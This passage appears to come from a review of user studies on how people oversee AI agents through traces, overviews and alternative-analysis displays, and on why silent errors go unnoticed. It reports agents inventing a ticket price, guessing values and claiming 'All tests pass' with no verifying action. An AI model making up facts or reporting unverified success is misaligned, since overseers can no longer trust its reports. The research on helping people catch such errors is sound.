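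The kind of error also affects whether people catch it. A failed command usually produces an error message that software can colour red, but when an agent makes up a ticket price, there is no error message to highlight.

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* supports this explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the faults that the checks missed, while remaining confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others had evidence of it but misread it.

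Even when a display marks failures, people have to work out which ones matter. One VibeTrace user saw three red marks in a long run that was supposed to produce a web page. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did not affect the result. The other two both appeared because the agent had no tool for writing files, which was also why it produced no web page.

### Too much detail or too little

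People can spot an error in how an agent carried out a step only by looking at the details, but reading all of them is exhausting. In the first Magentic-UI study, nine of the 12 participants complained about long or repetitive plans, text and screenshots. Shorter displays are easier to read but can hide the error. For example, a flowchart might show that the agent looked up the prices but not that it guessed one of them.

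People seem to recognise this conflict. Participants in the second study ranked the three short displays and the full trace by preference, and the full trace came last on average. Eight of them also ranked the same displays by how well they would help with checking, and the full trace came first.

VibeTrace and the new Magentic-UI design both compromise by giving people an overview from which they can open the details, but people have to open the right ones. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study sometimes looked at only some of the screenshots, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. In the third study, they often checked things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

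An overview would be more useful if it directed people to the doubtful steps. VibeTrace can do this for commands that fail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest something similar for reports: marking any claim about a result, such as "All tests pass", when the log contains no action that could have verified it. They didn't test whether this would help people catch more errors, but it would make some silent errors visible, and people are much better at noticing visible errors.

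Following an agent's plan and actions would not help people catch choices that the agent never mentions. The aquarium charges Washington state residents less, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Even a complete and accurate log of the run wouldn't have contained the resident price, because the agent didn't look for it.

A display can fill this gap by showing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested this with 48 people who used AI-generated analyses to answer questions about data. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several defensible analyses with different results. People who saw the alternatives relied less on the extreme result but found the task more demanding. People who saw only one analysis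 rarely thought of other ways to do it. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three.
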